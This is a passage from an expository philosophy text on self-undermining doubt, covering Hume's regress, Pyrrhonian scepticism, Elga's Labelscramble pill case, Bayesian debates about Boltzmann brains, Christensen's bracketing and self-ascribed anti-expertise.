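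A doubt may also have no effect. Suppose you think you get 90 per cent of such questions right, and you realise the true figure could just as well be 85 or 95. The average is still 90, so you have no reason to change your confidence in this answer. Reflection can even raise confidence. Hume's own example is a mathematician who becomes surer of a proof each time he goes over it, and surer still when his friends approve of it. Roush and colleagues conclude that where a series of doubts will lead depends on the facts of the particular case, not on logic alone.

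The philosopher David Stove called Hume's regress one of the worst arguments ever to take in a man of genius, a verdict that *Scepticism with regard to Reason* describes as extreme but not untypical. It seems too harsh, because some people's doubts don't shrink from one step to the next. Aisha is nearly one of them when she is alone at altitude. Each time she asks how well she has judged her own condition, she answers with the same oxygen-starved brain, so she has as much reason to distrust the tenth answer as the first. If nothing else tells her how much fuel she has, she should end up with no opinion about whether she can reach Hawaii.

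### The ladder and the purgative

The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics aimed to have no opinion on a much larger scale. We know their arguments mainly from Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century. At the end of *Against the Logicians*, he answers an objection to his arguments against the existence of proof. His opponents say that if these arguments aren't proofs, nobody ought to believe their conclusion, and if they are, then proofs exist and the sceptic has refuted himself.

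One of Sextus's answers is that a sceptic doesn't claim to have proved anything. The arguments for and against proof both seem persuasive to the sceptic for the moment, so he suspends judgement. Sextus also considers what follows if the argument against proof does away with itself along with all the others. He compares it to a purgative, a drug that flushes itself out of the body together with the fluids the doctor wanted to remove, and to a ladder that a man can kick over after climbing it to a high place.

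These comparisons work only if the argument ends in suspended judgement. A man on a roof no longer needs the ladder to hold him up, and a person who has stopped having an opinion about whether there are proofs may not need an argument to go on having none. But a person who believes that there are no proofs does need a reason, and she has just rejected the one she had. The same limit applies to a debunker who casts doubt on all reasoning. She can leave her listeners unsure whether to trust reason, as Sextus did with proof, but if she wants them to believe that reason is unreliable, she has to give them grounds that her own argument doesn't undermine.

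The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* distinguishes the charge of self-refutation from Hume's objection to the Pyrrhonists. Hume thought that nature is too strong for anyone to live by Pyrrhonist principles, however coherent they are.

### Rinard's argument that the sceptic should turn back

Rinard, in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, argues that suspending judgement is irrational too, and that a sceptic who sees this should go back to trusting her senses. She starts from a familiar argument for scepticism about the external world. Your evidence about the world consists of how things appear to you, and they would appear the same if you were a bodiless brain in a vat. If nothing else favours the ordinary view of your situation, you aren't justified in rejecting that possibility, and so you aren't justified in believing you have hands.

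Rinard points out that a parallel argument applies to the past. If you were a brain that its creators could keep going for only one minute, and they had given you false memories of a whole life, your memories would be just as they are now. So a sceptic about the external world should also be a sceptic about the past. This affects reasoning, because nobody can hold all the steps of a long argument in mind at once, so when you reach the conclusion you rely on your memory of having gone through the earlier steps. Rinard imagines a woman who finishes a long argument and then learns that she has taken a drug that creates false memories. If she can't recall the steps and has no other grounds for the conclusion, she should suspend judgement about it. A sceptic about the past is in this position with every long argument.

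But the reasoning behind this result is itself long. Someone who accepts it believes, on the basis of a long argument, that it is irrational to believe anything on the basis of a long argument. She therefore has a belief she considers irrational, and Rinard thinks a rational person can't be in this state. Rinard compares her to an investor who is sure his evidence doesn't justify expecting the stock market to return at least 8 per cent a year, but who expects this anyway and invests all his savings.

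So far this shows only that the sceptic should stop believing in scepticism, and she might suspend judgement instead. Rinard thinks this fails too. If the sceptic believes that she ought to suspend judgement, she believes it because of a long argument, and she has suspended judgement about whether such arguments justify anything. If she has no opinion about whether she ought to suspend judgement, she has no reason to resist when she sees her hands and feels inclined to believe in them. Rinard also holds that there is always some rational attitude to take, because otherwise rationality couldn't guide us. She concludes that, since believing in scepticism and suspending judgement are both irrational, we are rationally required to believe that scepticism is false.

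To get from the claim that nobody can rationally believe scepticism to the conclusion that it is false, Rinard also needs the premises that suspending judgement is irrational and that some attitude must be rational. A sceptic can question both. Sextus, for example, would not resist the inclination to believe he has hands. He would go along with how things appear and offer no opinion about how they really are.

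Rinard considers a person whose memory is good enough to hold the whole case for scepticism in mind at once. This person could accept it without undermining herself, since for her it isn't a long argument. Rinard replies that ordinary people shouldn't copy this person's opinion, because they would need a long argument to justify doing so, and that someone with this ability need not be ideally rational in other ways. This is a fair answer about what people with ordinary memories may believe, but it also shows that their trouble with the sceptical argument could come from the limits of their memory rather than a fault in the argument.

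Satta, in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, replies on the sceptic's behalf that many sceptics deny only that we have knowledge of the external world, and allow that we have justified beliefs about it. A sceptic who takes the same view of the past is still justified in trusting her memory, so she can follow a long argument. Satta adds that a sceptic may care more about having accurate beliefs than about being rational, if she has no reason to think that being rational makes her beliefs more accurate. She may also treat suspended judgement as the default, the attitude to take when there is no good reason for another.

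Janvid's *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism* (2025) raises four objections to Rinard's argument. One targets a step in the argument, and another is that rationality and justification are different. A third is that Rinard doesn't show that anything is wrong with the sceptical arguments, so they remain as threatening as before. Rinard admits that she doesn't identify the false premise, but she thinks that a former sceptic who has seen where the premises lead can rationally decline to accept them again, even though they still seem plausible. Janvid's last objection is that if the sceptic's position does undermine itself, this can support a Pyrrhonian kind of scepticism instead. Rinard's own argument would then be a step towards Pyrrhonian scepticism, as in Sextus's ladder.

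### Machuca's case for suspending judgement

Comparing two arguments about evolution leads Machuca to suspend judgement. The first, the global debunking argument, assumes that false beliefs can serve survival as well as true ones, and it undermines itself. The second assumes instead that mostly true beliefs serve survival better, and concludes that we are justified in thinking our faculties reliable, but it is epistemically circular. Machuca suggests that a person who believes in evolution and thinks carefully about it is stuck between these two arguments, and that by the standards of non-sceptics she should suspend judgement about her own reliability. He describes suspending judgement as the way he happens to react, and doesn't claim that it is objectively correct.

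Some philosophers think that circularity is not always a fault. Michael Bergmann says it is harmful only for people who already doubt the faculty in question, or should doubt it. In his example, a sceptical argument has led Tom to doubt his senses, so a circular argument can't help him. Becky has never doubted hers and only wonders how she came to believe that they are reliable. If she learns that she came to believe this by using them, she needn't worry. Machuca replies that Bergmann excuses Becky because he finds radical scepticism highly implausible, and that if its implausibility excuses her, it should also have kept Tom from doubting. He suspects that philosophers accept circular arguments mainly because they see no other way to avoid scepticism. Moon, for one, admits that such arguments make him uncomfortable.

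Machuca may be right about their motives, but the comparison of the two arguments doesn't by itself lead to suspended judgement. If neither argument supports its conclusion, hearing both gives a person no new reason to change her mind. Becky already trusted her senses, so she should suspend judgement only if that trust needed an argument from the start, or if she has some evidence that her senses really might be unreliable. Aisha has such evidence, because she can read her altitude off a dial without doing any arithmetic. The reader of the travel book has it too, because a healthy author wouldn't have written its last page. Becky can't show that her faculties are reliable without using them, but this isn't evidence against them, since it would be just as true if they were perfect.

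## Using probabilities to test for instability

Suppose the author of a travel book says he wrote it while delirious. A reader can ask how likely he was to say this if he was healthy, and how likely if he was delirious, without deciding whether to trust the remark. Probability theory turns this into a test for debunking arguments. A thinker asks how likely a faculty was to produce its output under each hypothesis, judged as if the output had not yet come in, rather than whether to trust the faculty now.

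### Priors, likelihoods and updating

The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before a particular piece of evidence comes in. The likelihood of the evidence on a hypothesis is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true. Updating means revising the prior probability in light of the evidence. The new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. If the evidence is six times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other, the odds in favor of the first become six times what they were.

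Suppose that Aisha, the pilot with the dead radio, thinks before she does her subtraction that there is a 10 per cent chance she is hypoxic. She estimates that a hypoxic pilot in her position would calculate a time over thirty minutes on 60 flights out of 100, either because she really has been up that long or because she has muddled the sum. A clear-headed pilot would do so on 10 flights out of 100. So in 100 flights like hers, 10 pilots are hypoxic and 6 of them get a result that long, while 90 are clear-headed and 9 of them do. Of the 15 who get a result over thirty minutes, 6 are hypoxic, so if Aisha gets one, she should now be 40 per cent confident that she is hypoxic.

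She takes the fifty minutes as a symptom, much as a doctor can take slurred speech as a symptom without asking whether the words are true. Her figure of 40 per cent already allows for the possibility that she muddled the sum, so considering it again gives her no reason to change the figure.

### The pill that scrambles labels

Elga applies the test to a case that seems to have no stable answer. You are fairly certain that a bottle contains only aspirin, and you swallow a pill without reading the label. Then you look at the label and seem to read that the pills are Labelscramble, a fictional drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you think you haven't taken this drug, you have no reason to distrust your eyes, so you should believe the label and conclude that you have taken it. If you think you have taken it, you can't trust what you read, which was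 your only reason to think so.

What you should believe depends on what else could have made you see that label. Elga works through three versions of the case, and invented numbers make them easier to follow.

Suppose that only taking Labelscramble could make you seem to read its description. You are certain beforehand that it is the only hallucinogen around, that the bottle has the right label, and that your eyesight is otherwise perfect. You think there is one chance in a thousand that the pills are Labelscramble, and you know that the drug picks at random from 200 descriptions, one of which is its own. In a million cases like this, you have taken Labelscramble in 1,000, and in 5 of those you seem to read its description. In the other 999,000 you have taken aspirin and never seem to read it. So if you seem to read it, you should be certain that you took Labelscramble, that you are hallucinating,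 and that the hallucination matches the real label by luck.

Now suppose you can think of 100 things that might be wrong. For example, the pills might be Labelscramble or some other hallucinogen, somebody might have put random labels on the bottles, or your eyes might be failing. You give each a prior of one in 100,000, and each would make you seem to read "Labelscramble" one time in 200. If nothing is wrong, the chance of seeing that label is one in a billion. In a trillion cases, each of the 100 explanations would make you seem to read "Labelscramble" 50,000 times, for a total of 5 million, and you would see it about 1,000 times when nothing is wrong. After looking, you should be more than 99.9 per cent confident that something is wrong, but only about 1 per cent confident that the pills are Labelscramble.

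**Random gibberish.** Suppose that, in the case with a hundred rivals, Labelscramble makes you hallucinate a label of 100 random characters, while a bottle with a random label always carries one of 200 real drug descriptions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible strings, nearly all of them gibberish. A sensible description of Labelscramble is therefore more than 10¹⁴⁰ times as likely on a random label as in a Labelscramble hallucination. So if you read that you took Labelscramble, you should be almost certain that you didn't.

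None of these conclusions is unstable. If there are no rivals, your reason for thinking you took the drug is that nobody who took aspirin would have seen that label, and you knew this without reading any labels. A faculty's output can be evidence that the faculty is faulty. Elga thinks the appearance of a loop comes partly from finding it odd that the same output can also happen to be correct, and partly from assuming that if no single explanation becomes probable, you have no reason to think anything is wrong.

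*Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, an earlier draft (Elga 2024), compares this to finding out that someone is a liar. You stop believing what he tells you, but you can still reason from the fact that he said it.

### Brains that form by chance

One case from cosmology casts doubt on almost everything a person remembers. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, traces it to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our part of the universe might have become orderly by chance. Particles moving at random for long enough will occasionally fall into an orderly arrangement. The astronomer Arthur Eddington pointed out a flaw in 1931. Small orderly regions form by chance far more often than large ones, so if observers arise this way, most should have hardly any order around them.

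The limiting case is a Boltzmann brain, a lone conscious brain that forms by chance in otherwise nearly empty space. A few of these brains will happen to have the same experiences and apparent memories as you, but nothing they seem to remember ever happened to them.

Carroll estimates that such a brain would take about 10 to the power of 10⁶⁶ years to appear. A universe that ends after a few tens of billions of years will therefore contain practically none, but in one that lasts long enough, they will outnumber ordinary observers by so much that the exact definition of a brain doesn't matter.

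The model that currently fits astronomers' observations best is arguably of this long-lasting sort. In it, empty space has a constant energy that makes the universe's expansion accelerate forever, and space never cools quite to absolute zero. The remaining warmth might be enough to produce fluctuations. Carroll thinks this is still an open question, because he and two colleagues have argued that nothing really happens in a universe that has settled into its final quantum state. Our kind of empty space might also decay into another kind before any brains have time to form.

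You can't tell by looking around whether you are such a brain. Observing the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang twice, a moment apart, doesn't settle it either. A chance arrangement would not last between observations, but Carroll points out that, in a universe full of fluctuations, nearly everyone who remembers having looked twice is a fluctuation too.

Three claims now conflict:

- **Full universe.** The scientific evidence makes it probable that the universe contains vast numbers of Boltzmann brains with experiences exactly like yours.
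- **Indifference.** If it does, you should think you are as likely to be any one of the observers with your experiences as any other, and so almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.
- **Ordinary life.** You are probably not a Boltzmann brain.

Most writers give up either the full universe or indifference. The philosopher Avni instead argues that someone who seems to remember strong evidence for a full universe should think she is probably a Boltzmann brain, even though this defeats the evidence.

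### Carroll's prior of nearly zero

Carroll gives up the claim that the evidence supports a full universe. He calls theories that predict a full universe cognitively unstable, because anyone who accepts one should think that her knowledge of physics, including her reasons for the theory, probably arose by chance. He therefore recommends giving such theories a prior of "zero (or at least very close to it)". Updating multiplies the prior odds, so a theory that starts at zero stays there whatever astronomers find.

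Carroll avoids the simpler argument that most observers in such a universe would be Boltzmann brains and you are not one, so the theory is probably false. An example from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki makes this kind of reasoning look too powerful. Suppose there is an even chance that Jupiter's atmosphere holds a trillion intelligent beings. If you reason as though you were picked at random from all the intelligent beings in the solar system, then finding that you are human makes it less than 1 per cent probable that the Jovians exist, although nobody has looked at Jupiter. Carroll prefers to compare you only with observers who have exactly your experiences and memories, which excludes the Jovians but includes the Boltzmann brains that match you.

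Elga's draft describes an odd consequence of the near-zero prior. If theories on which most observers like us are deceived get almost no probability, the same should presumably apply to a future in which people create huge numbers of deceived simulated minds. Suppose people plan a system that will create such minds if and only if its sensors detect a nuclear war. Anyone certain that the minds will never exist must conclude either that something will always stop people from building the system or that the system will prevent nuclear war, and neither conclusion is believable.

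Maggiani reports another objection, from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*. If a conspiracy controlled all your evidence, including your evidence about the conspiracy, you could never find good evidence for it, but that wouldn't make its existence almost impossible. Carroll assigns the low prior partly because, he says, we could not go on doing science if we believed a self-undermining theory. That is a reason to hope the theory is false, but a prior should reflect how plausible the theory is.

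### Orderly experiences as evidence

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees with Carroll that these theories are unstable but thinks conventional Bayesian reasoning can rule them out. Elga explains Page's point with the gibberish version of the pill. A brain that formed by chance could have any experience, and most would be meaningless jumbles, whereas a human's experiences are mostly orderly. Suppose, using absurdly low numbers, that a human could have a million different experiences and a Boltzmann brain a trillion, all equally likely. Then your present experience is a million times as likely if you are human.

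Elga uses this to compare the hypothesis that you are a human in a universe too small for Boltzmann brains with the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain in a large one. He leaves out the hypothesis that you are a human in a large universe because the indifference claim, which he grants for the sake of argument, makes it very improbable. Astronomical evidence for a large universe is surprising if the universe is small, but any particular orderly experience may be far more surprising if you are a Boltzmann brain. If so, you should conclude that the universe is small and that the astronomical evidence is misleading.

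The result changes if the astronomical evidence is so strong that scientists in a small universe would almost never find it. Other explanations that were too improbable to matter then come back in, for example that everyone you know is an actor in a conspiracy, that you are insane, or that alien scientists are stimulating your brain in a vat. Each version of the pill case has a counterpart:

| Pill case | Cosmological counterpart | What you should believe |
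|---|---|---|
| Random gibberish | Your orderly experiences are much less likely if you are a Boltzmann brain than if you are a human in a small universe | You are an ordinary human and the universe is small |
| A hundred equally good rivals | The astronomical evidence is almost impossible in a small universe, and many kinds of deception explain it about equally well | Something is badly wrong, but you don't know what |
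| No rival explanation | The astronomical evidence is almost impossible in a small universe, and only a Boltzmann brain would be at all likely to have it | You are a Boltzmann brain |

Elga thinks no plausible assumptions lead to the last row. But he mainly argues that even there you would not have to keep changing your mind, because your view would rest on the likelihoods, not on trust in your memories. This answers the charge of instability but does not settle which row applies to us.

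### Evidence that reaches us through records

Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, distinguishes the primary evidence, which bears directly on a theory, from the proximal evidence, which is mostly records and testimony about the primary evidence. Most people who believe something about cosmology, for example, have never measured a galaxy and rely on proximal evidence. Wallace uses this distinction to argue that self-undermining theories lack the support they seem to have.

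An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a theory predicts dim supernovae with a probability of 0.9, and its rival predicts them with a probability of 0.1. If records are faithful, a report of dim supernovae favours the theory by nine to one. But suppose the theory also implies that your records arose at random, with 200 equally likely possible contents. Then the probability of finding this report is 0.005 on the theory and still 0.1 on the rival, so the report favours the rival by twenty to one. The theory fits dim supernovae well, but your evidence is a report of them, and the theory gives you no reason to expect that report over any other.

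Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, reach a similar conclusion. The usual argument that you are a Boltzmann brain starts from the laws of physics and everything you can observe now, including records. But laws connect what happens at different times, so inferring them requires knowledge of the past, which physicists have only through records and memories. If those are reliable, you are not a Boltzmann brain, and if they aren't, you have no reason to believe the laws the argument starts from.

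Rovelli and Wolpert compare the argument to a murder case with two security videos. Bob had a grudge against John, and his fingerprints are on the gun. One video shows Bob in John's house when John died. The other shows a robber taking the gun from Bob's coat and shooting John. Someone who sees only the first video will probably blame Bob, and Rovelli and Wolpert think that someone who keeps the laws while throwing away the records that support them makes the same mistake.

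This is a good objection to anyone who trusts physics and uses it to argue that our memories are false. It is less good as a general defence, because it assumes that we must either take the records to be reliable or learn nothing from them. In the pill case there is a third option, which is to treat a record as an event that needs explaining and ask how likely it was if records are reliable and how likely if they aren't. Rovelli and Wolpert say that they have shown a fault in the standard argument but have not shown that its conclusion is false.

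Rovelli and Wolpert also describe a version that doesn't contradict itself. Suppose the whole world, people and records included, came together by chance exactly 500 years ago. Your memories of your own life and the records of the last five centuries would then be accurate. No present evidence could confirm or refute this, so they group it with the countless other hypotheses that science ignores. Moving that moment back 13 billion years turns it into the accepted view that the universe began in an extremely orderly state, which a lot of cosmological evidence supports.

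### A model with limits

If something is wrong, it may be something ordinary. Maggiani suggests that the current cosmological model is not valid for the immense times that Boltzmann brains would need. Physicists already treat other theories this way. They can describe a solid as continuous, even though the equations give infinite answers at very small scales, because they know that solids consist of atoms and stop applying the equations at about the size of an atom.

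Maggiani mentions several possible theories that agree with the current model about everything astronomers have seen but differ about the far future. Empty space might decay, though Page has estimated that this would have to happen within about 20 billion years to prevent the problem. The energy that drives the expansion might grow until it tears everything apart, or weaken until the universe collapses. Since these theories predict few or no Boltzmann brains, astronomical evidence can support them in the ordinary way, but it can give little support to the claim that the current model holds for ever.

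Boltzmann brains belong to a time about which astronomers have no evidence, so this answer requires very little change to science. The answer would not help if we had direct evidence of such brains nearby. Maggiani also admits that many theories predict them, and that the combined probability of these theories might be considerable even if each theory is improbable. To rule them all out, he needs the prior assumption that we are probably not in any universe these theories describe, and he leaves the defence of this assumption to the traditional debate about scepticism.

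### What if the evidence kept getting stronger?

Maggiani's answer becomes harder to accept as the evidence for a full universe improves. In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard imagines that you seem to remember a firm consensus among cosmologists that their best models predict a full universe. Either the prediction is true, or cosmologists agree but are wrong, or there is no such consensus and you have acquired many misleading appearances. Pittard accepts the indifference claim, so he thinks you can keep your normal trust in your beliefs only if the cosmologists are wrong.

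Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a massive deception is one in a million, and that such a deception would give you these appearances one time in a thousand. The probability of both is then one in a billion. If scientists in a universe without Boltzmann brains would find such strong but misleading evidence one time in a thousand, an honest mistake is a million times as probable as a deception. If they would find it only one time in a trillion, a deception is a thousand times as probable as an honest mistake.

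Pittard thinks the evidence is far too weak for this at present, but he argues that the worry would be serious if the case for a full universe became as strong as the case for multiple galaxies. The worry doesn't depend on believing that you are a Boltzmann brain, so refuting that belief wouldn't remove it. This is a much larger version of the pill case with a hundred rivals. Stability is not reassuring here, because a person could settle on the belief that something has gone terribly wrong with her picture of the world.

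### Giving up indifference

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, accept that scientific evidence could make a full universe probable, but deny that you would then probably be a Boltzmann brain. They assume that, before you learned any cosmology, you were justified in being highly confident that you were an ordinary observer. Suppose your odds of being a Boltzmann brain were 1 to 100, which is far too high. To raise them to even, you would need evidence 100 times as likely if you are a Boltzmann brain as if you are an ordinary observer. Your actual evidence is orderly, so it is less likely if you are a Boltzmann brain, and it should make you even more confident that you aren't one.

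But some Boltzmann brains do have orderly experiences. Dogramaci and Schoenfield agree that your evidence supports the hypothesis that you are one of those, and say that this is harmless. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that you are deceived. Deceived people are equally likely to seem to see any of 1,000 things, and other people any of 100, with a cup of coffee on both lists. If you then seem to see a cup of coffee, the probability that you are deceived and seeming to see coffee rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, but the probability that you are deceived at all falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

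They think people go wrong by assuming that if A supports B and B supports C, then A must support C. The evidence supports a full universe, and a full universe makes it more probable that you are a Boltzmann brain, but it doesn't follow that the evidence makes it more probable that you are one. Suppose a ball lands on a roulette wheel. Learning that it landed on 1 or 2 raises the probability that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 raises the probability that it landed on 3 or 4. But if it landed on 1 or 2, it can't have landed on 3 or 4.

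Someone who accepts indifference can therefore use the same fact about orderly experiences to argue, as Page does, that the universe isn't full of Boltzmann brains, while someone who rejects indifference can use it to argue that she isn't one even if the universe is full of them. But the fact doesn't let someone accept both indifference and a universe full of Boltzmann brains and still conclude that she is an ordinary observer. If there are enough Boltzmann brains, even the rare ones with exactly her orderly experiences outnumber the ordinary observers who have them.

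Dogramaci and Schoenfield therefore have to defend the view that you may be confident of belonging to a tiny minority of the observers who share your evidence. The philosopher David Builes argues that such confidence is arbitrary. Two observers in the same universe with the same evidence agree about everything except which of them they are, so the usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis, such as simplicity, don't apply. Dogramaci and Schoenfield reply that requiring indifference between such observers has absurd results. For instance, they argue, you could not be confident of a full universe even on the condition that you are an ordinary observer with perfectly reliable faculties. Pittard answers that this argument rests on subtle confusions and that the requirement has no such result.

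### A disagreement about the external world

*Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, July 2026) is a joint paper by two researchers who disagree about whether an external physical world fundamentally exists. One is a realist, and the other defends Algorithmic Idealism, the theory that a person at any moment is an abstract pattern of information and not any particular piece of matter. A human brain and a Boltzmann brain can both represent your pattern, so on this view it makes no sense to ask which of them you are, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or on your right.

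The idealist thinks you can still ask what you will experience next. The theory gives higher probability to futures that continue the regularities in your present state, in the sense that a short computer program could produce them. A future in which life goes on as normal is one of these. A Boltzmann brain that survives a little longer has chaotic experiences next, so the theory makes those experiences improbable however many such brains exist.

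The realist objects that a person's state includes things she isn't conscious of. An insect's nervous system might register the edge of a table before the insect is aware of it, which would make its fall predictable. A Boltzmann brain's state might register the chaos around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. The idealist replies that nearly all Boltzmann brains have almost no correlation with their surroundings, so their states don't help to predict what comes next.

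This reply is plausible about the physics, but it works only for someone who already accepts that there is no fact about which brain she is. A realist will say there is such a fact and she still doesn't know it. The idealist's current mathematical model also assumes that nobody forgets anything, which is an awkward simplification for a problem about false memories.

### What the test assumes

To use the test, a thinker needs priors and likelihoods that don't depend on the faculty she doubts. Elga's draft explains how to get them with a story about two routes to a city called Shangri-La. Everyone who arrives by route A has their memory of the route replaced by a false memory of route B. A traveller tosses one coin to choose her route and another to choose whether to sing about peace or joy. She takes route B and sings about peace, and on the way she is certain of both. In the city, she should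 still be sure of the song but only 50 per cent confident that she took route B, because she would remember route B either way.

Ordinary updating can't produce this result, because it never lowers a probability that has reached 1. Returning to her beliefs from before the journey wouldn't work either, since she would also lose her belief about the song. Elga's solution is for her to stop trusting that one memory, keep everything else, and treat the fact that she seems to remember route B as evidence. If the city altered the memories of only 30 per cent of those who came by route A, she should be about 77 per cent confident that she took route B, since 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.15) is about 0.77.

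In the Boltzmann case, setting aside the doubted beliefs leaves almost nothing, because the doubt covers nearly all of a person's memories, and with them her knowledge of physics and of ordinary life. Asked what his method implies here, Elga answers, "I have no idea, and maybe nothing." He thinks there may be a fact about how probable everything would be with all those beliefs set aside, but he can't see how to work it out. A naturalist who used the test on Plantinga's argument would have the same trouble, because that argument casts doubt on all her faculties. The dispute between Koon and Vavova over evolution and moral error also depends partly on a prior of this kind.

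The choice of updating rule matters too. The reasoning that favours a small universe treats you, roughly, as a random choice from the observers a theory says exist. Maggiani describes two other rules that give great weight to any theory with many observers who share your evidence. On those rules, a medieval peasant looking at a cloud of a particular shape already has overwhelming evidence for a universe full of Boltzmann brains, since a great many of them would be having exactly her experience. Maggiani sets these rules aside because this result has so little to do with cosmology. But the rule he relies on has a problem too, because it seems to imply that humanity will probably die out soon.

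These difficulties are much smaller when the doubt is narrow. Before take-off, Aisha could ask a flight doctor for her three percentages, work out the answer, and write on a card that a time over thirty minutes means a 40 per cent chance of hypoxia. In the air she would only have to read the card. A person who doubts her ability to reason can't prepare in this way, because she would need that ability both to work out the probabilities and to see what follows from them.

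## When the doubt is about reasoning itself

Someone who learns that she confuses red with green can still work out what to believe about traffic lights, because she knows how often her eyes mislead her and can check which lamp on the post is lit. Elga's pill case is similar, because the drug affects only what you seem to read. But when the fault is in your reasoning, you have to use that same reasoning to work out any correction.

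Probability theory can't easily describe this fault either. DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, gives numbers for the pilot's fuel problem. A full tank lasts for 20,000 miles, her tank is three-quarters full, and she has flown 5,000 of the 16,000 miles to Hawaii. It follows that she has enough fuel. If a claim follows logically from your evidence, its probability given that evidence is 1, and it stays at 1 whatever else you learn. A warning about thin air therefore can't lower it, although most people think the warning should make her less confident. Standard probability theory describes a thinker who never miscalculates, so it can't represent the chance that she has just miscalculated.

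### Setting one's own reasoning aside

Christensen imagines coffee containing a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get simple logic puzzles wrong almost every time. You drink it and are told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. You correctly conclude that Ferdinand is not a bull, and then you learn about the drug. You may be tempted to infer from your correct answer that you must be one of the 20 per cent who are immune, but Christensen thinks this would be absurd. He imagines videos of earlier subjects who insist that they are immune while defending ridiculous answers.

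The flaw in the reasoning is surprisingly hard to identify. None of its premises assumes that you are immune, and its rules of inference are valid whether you are or not, so it isn't circular in the usual ways. Christensen concludes that we need a further rule, which he calls bracketing. When you judge how likely it is that you reasoned well, you have to at least partly set that reasoning aside. The rule also applies to disagreements. If two friends with equally good records split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45, neither can dismiss the other's answer on the ground that her own is right.

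For a single calculation the rule works like this:

1. Put aside your answer and the steps that led to it.
2. Keep what doesn't depend on them, such as the wording of the puzzle, the fact that you reached an answer, and what you know about the drug.
3. Ask how often people in that position are right, and be about that confident in your answer.

This gives about 20 per cent for the puzzle. Christensen reports that some people he has talked to accept the 20 per cent, others think you should stay fully confident, and others choose something in between.

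Bracketing has a drawback, which Christensen illustrates with a juror who has overwhelming evidence against a man called Jocko. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin, she can drop her belief and still take all her evidence into account, because the evidence no longer points to Jocko. If she learns instead that someone has given her a drug that distorts her judgement of explanations, the evidence points to Jocko as strongly as before, but she can't trust her judgement of what it supports. She should become less confident, but then she no longer believes what her evidence best supports. Christensen accepts this result. He thinks evidence about our own reasoning can force us to fall short of some ideal, though one response may still be better than the rest.

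The rule gives no answer when the doubt covers all reasoning, because step 3 is itself reasoning. People on Christensen's drug can still understand the puzzle, and presumably can still get from "80 per cent of people are susceptible" to "I probably am". If a drug damaged every kind of inference, a person who set aside everything under suspicion would have no way to work out how confident to be, so she couldn't settle even on a low number or one half. Setting her reasoning aside only partly wouldn't help, since she would have to reason about how much to discount it. Vavova's dilemma has the same structure, because someone who sets aside all her views about reasons can't recognise evidence of error.

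A clear-headed friend could carry out step 3 for her, but not if the theory is that everybody's reasoning is corrupt, because that includes the friend's.

### Thinking that one is usually wrong

Whether someone can simply accept that her thinking is bad and carry on depends on how bad she thinks it is. Egan and Elga prove that there are limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is about a subject. To see why, suppose that a woman is 90 per cent confident of some claim p. She also thinks that 80 per cent of the beliefs she forms on such matters are false, and she has no reason to treat p as an exception.

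1. She knows that she believes p.
2. So, for her, "my belief about p is false" amounts to "p is false".
3. She is 10 per cent confident that p is false, so she should be 10 per cent confident that her belief is false.
4. Going by her record, she should be 80 per cent confident that her belief is false.
5. She can't coherently be both.

If she suspends judgement, as Egan and Elga advise, she no longer has a belief for the record to count against.

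The argument assumes that she knows what she believes and that her degrees of confidence are consistent with each other. It still allows a good deal of self-doubt. If she has a hundred beliefs on a subject and is 90 per cent confident of each, she must expect ten to be false. She can even think there is a 10 per cent chance that all hundred are false, perhaps because someone has deceived her about the whole subject. But she can't be 20 per cent confident that most of them are false, since a 20 per cent chance of at least 51 errors would by itself make her expect more than ten.

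She can also think that her first impressions are usually wrong. A compass that always points south is as useful as one that points north if you know that it does, and she could likewise reverse her hunches on yes-or-no questions. But she has a problem if the beliefs she reaches after correcting for her errors are usually wrong too. Christensen describes Egan and Elga's example of a man who always ends up with the wrong belief about which way to turn at difficult junctions, even when he goes against his first inclination.

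In a harder version, suspending judgement doesn't help him, because he also knows that whenever he suspends judgement, the correct way is left. Having no opinion then gives him a reason to believe "left", and as soon as he believes it he has reason to think it false. Christensen reports proposals from two philosophers. Earl Conee thinks the man should go on suspending judgement and refuse to infer that the correct way is left. Roy Sorensen thinks he should refuse to believe that he has this defect, however strong the evidence. Either way he ignores something his evidence strongly supports, and so falls short of an ideal, as Christensen argues.

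In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (2010), Bommarito argues that it can be rational to think oneself reliably wrong, and Christensen gives an example that supports a similar view. A credible psychologist tells you that you underestimate the intelligence of people with certain accents, that your attempts to compensate will fail, and that you can't stop yourself from forming such opinions. Since you can't suspend judgement, believing that you are usually wrong about these people may be the best you can do, even though it doesn't fit with your other beliefs. So the five-step argument shows that a combination of attitudes is incoherent, but it doesn't always show which of them to give up.

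Believing that you are merely unreliable doesn't raise this problem. Suppose the woman thinks that her beliefs on some evenly balanced yes-or-no questions are right half the time. She should then lower her confidence in each answer to 50 per cent, which is consistent with expecting half of her answers to be right.

People who know which way their judgement errs don't need to suspend it. DiPaolo imagines a Republican and a Democrat who each think it fairly likely that their own party will win the next presidential election. Both then learn that they tend to be too pessimistic about political outcomes they want. Each should become more confident that his party will win, although a third person who heard them both would see that they can't both be right.

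### Lasonen-Aarnio on the limits of defeat

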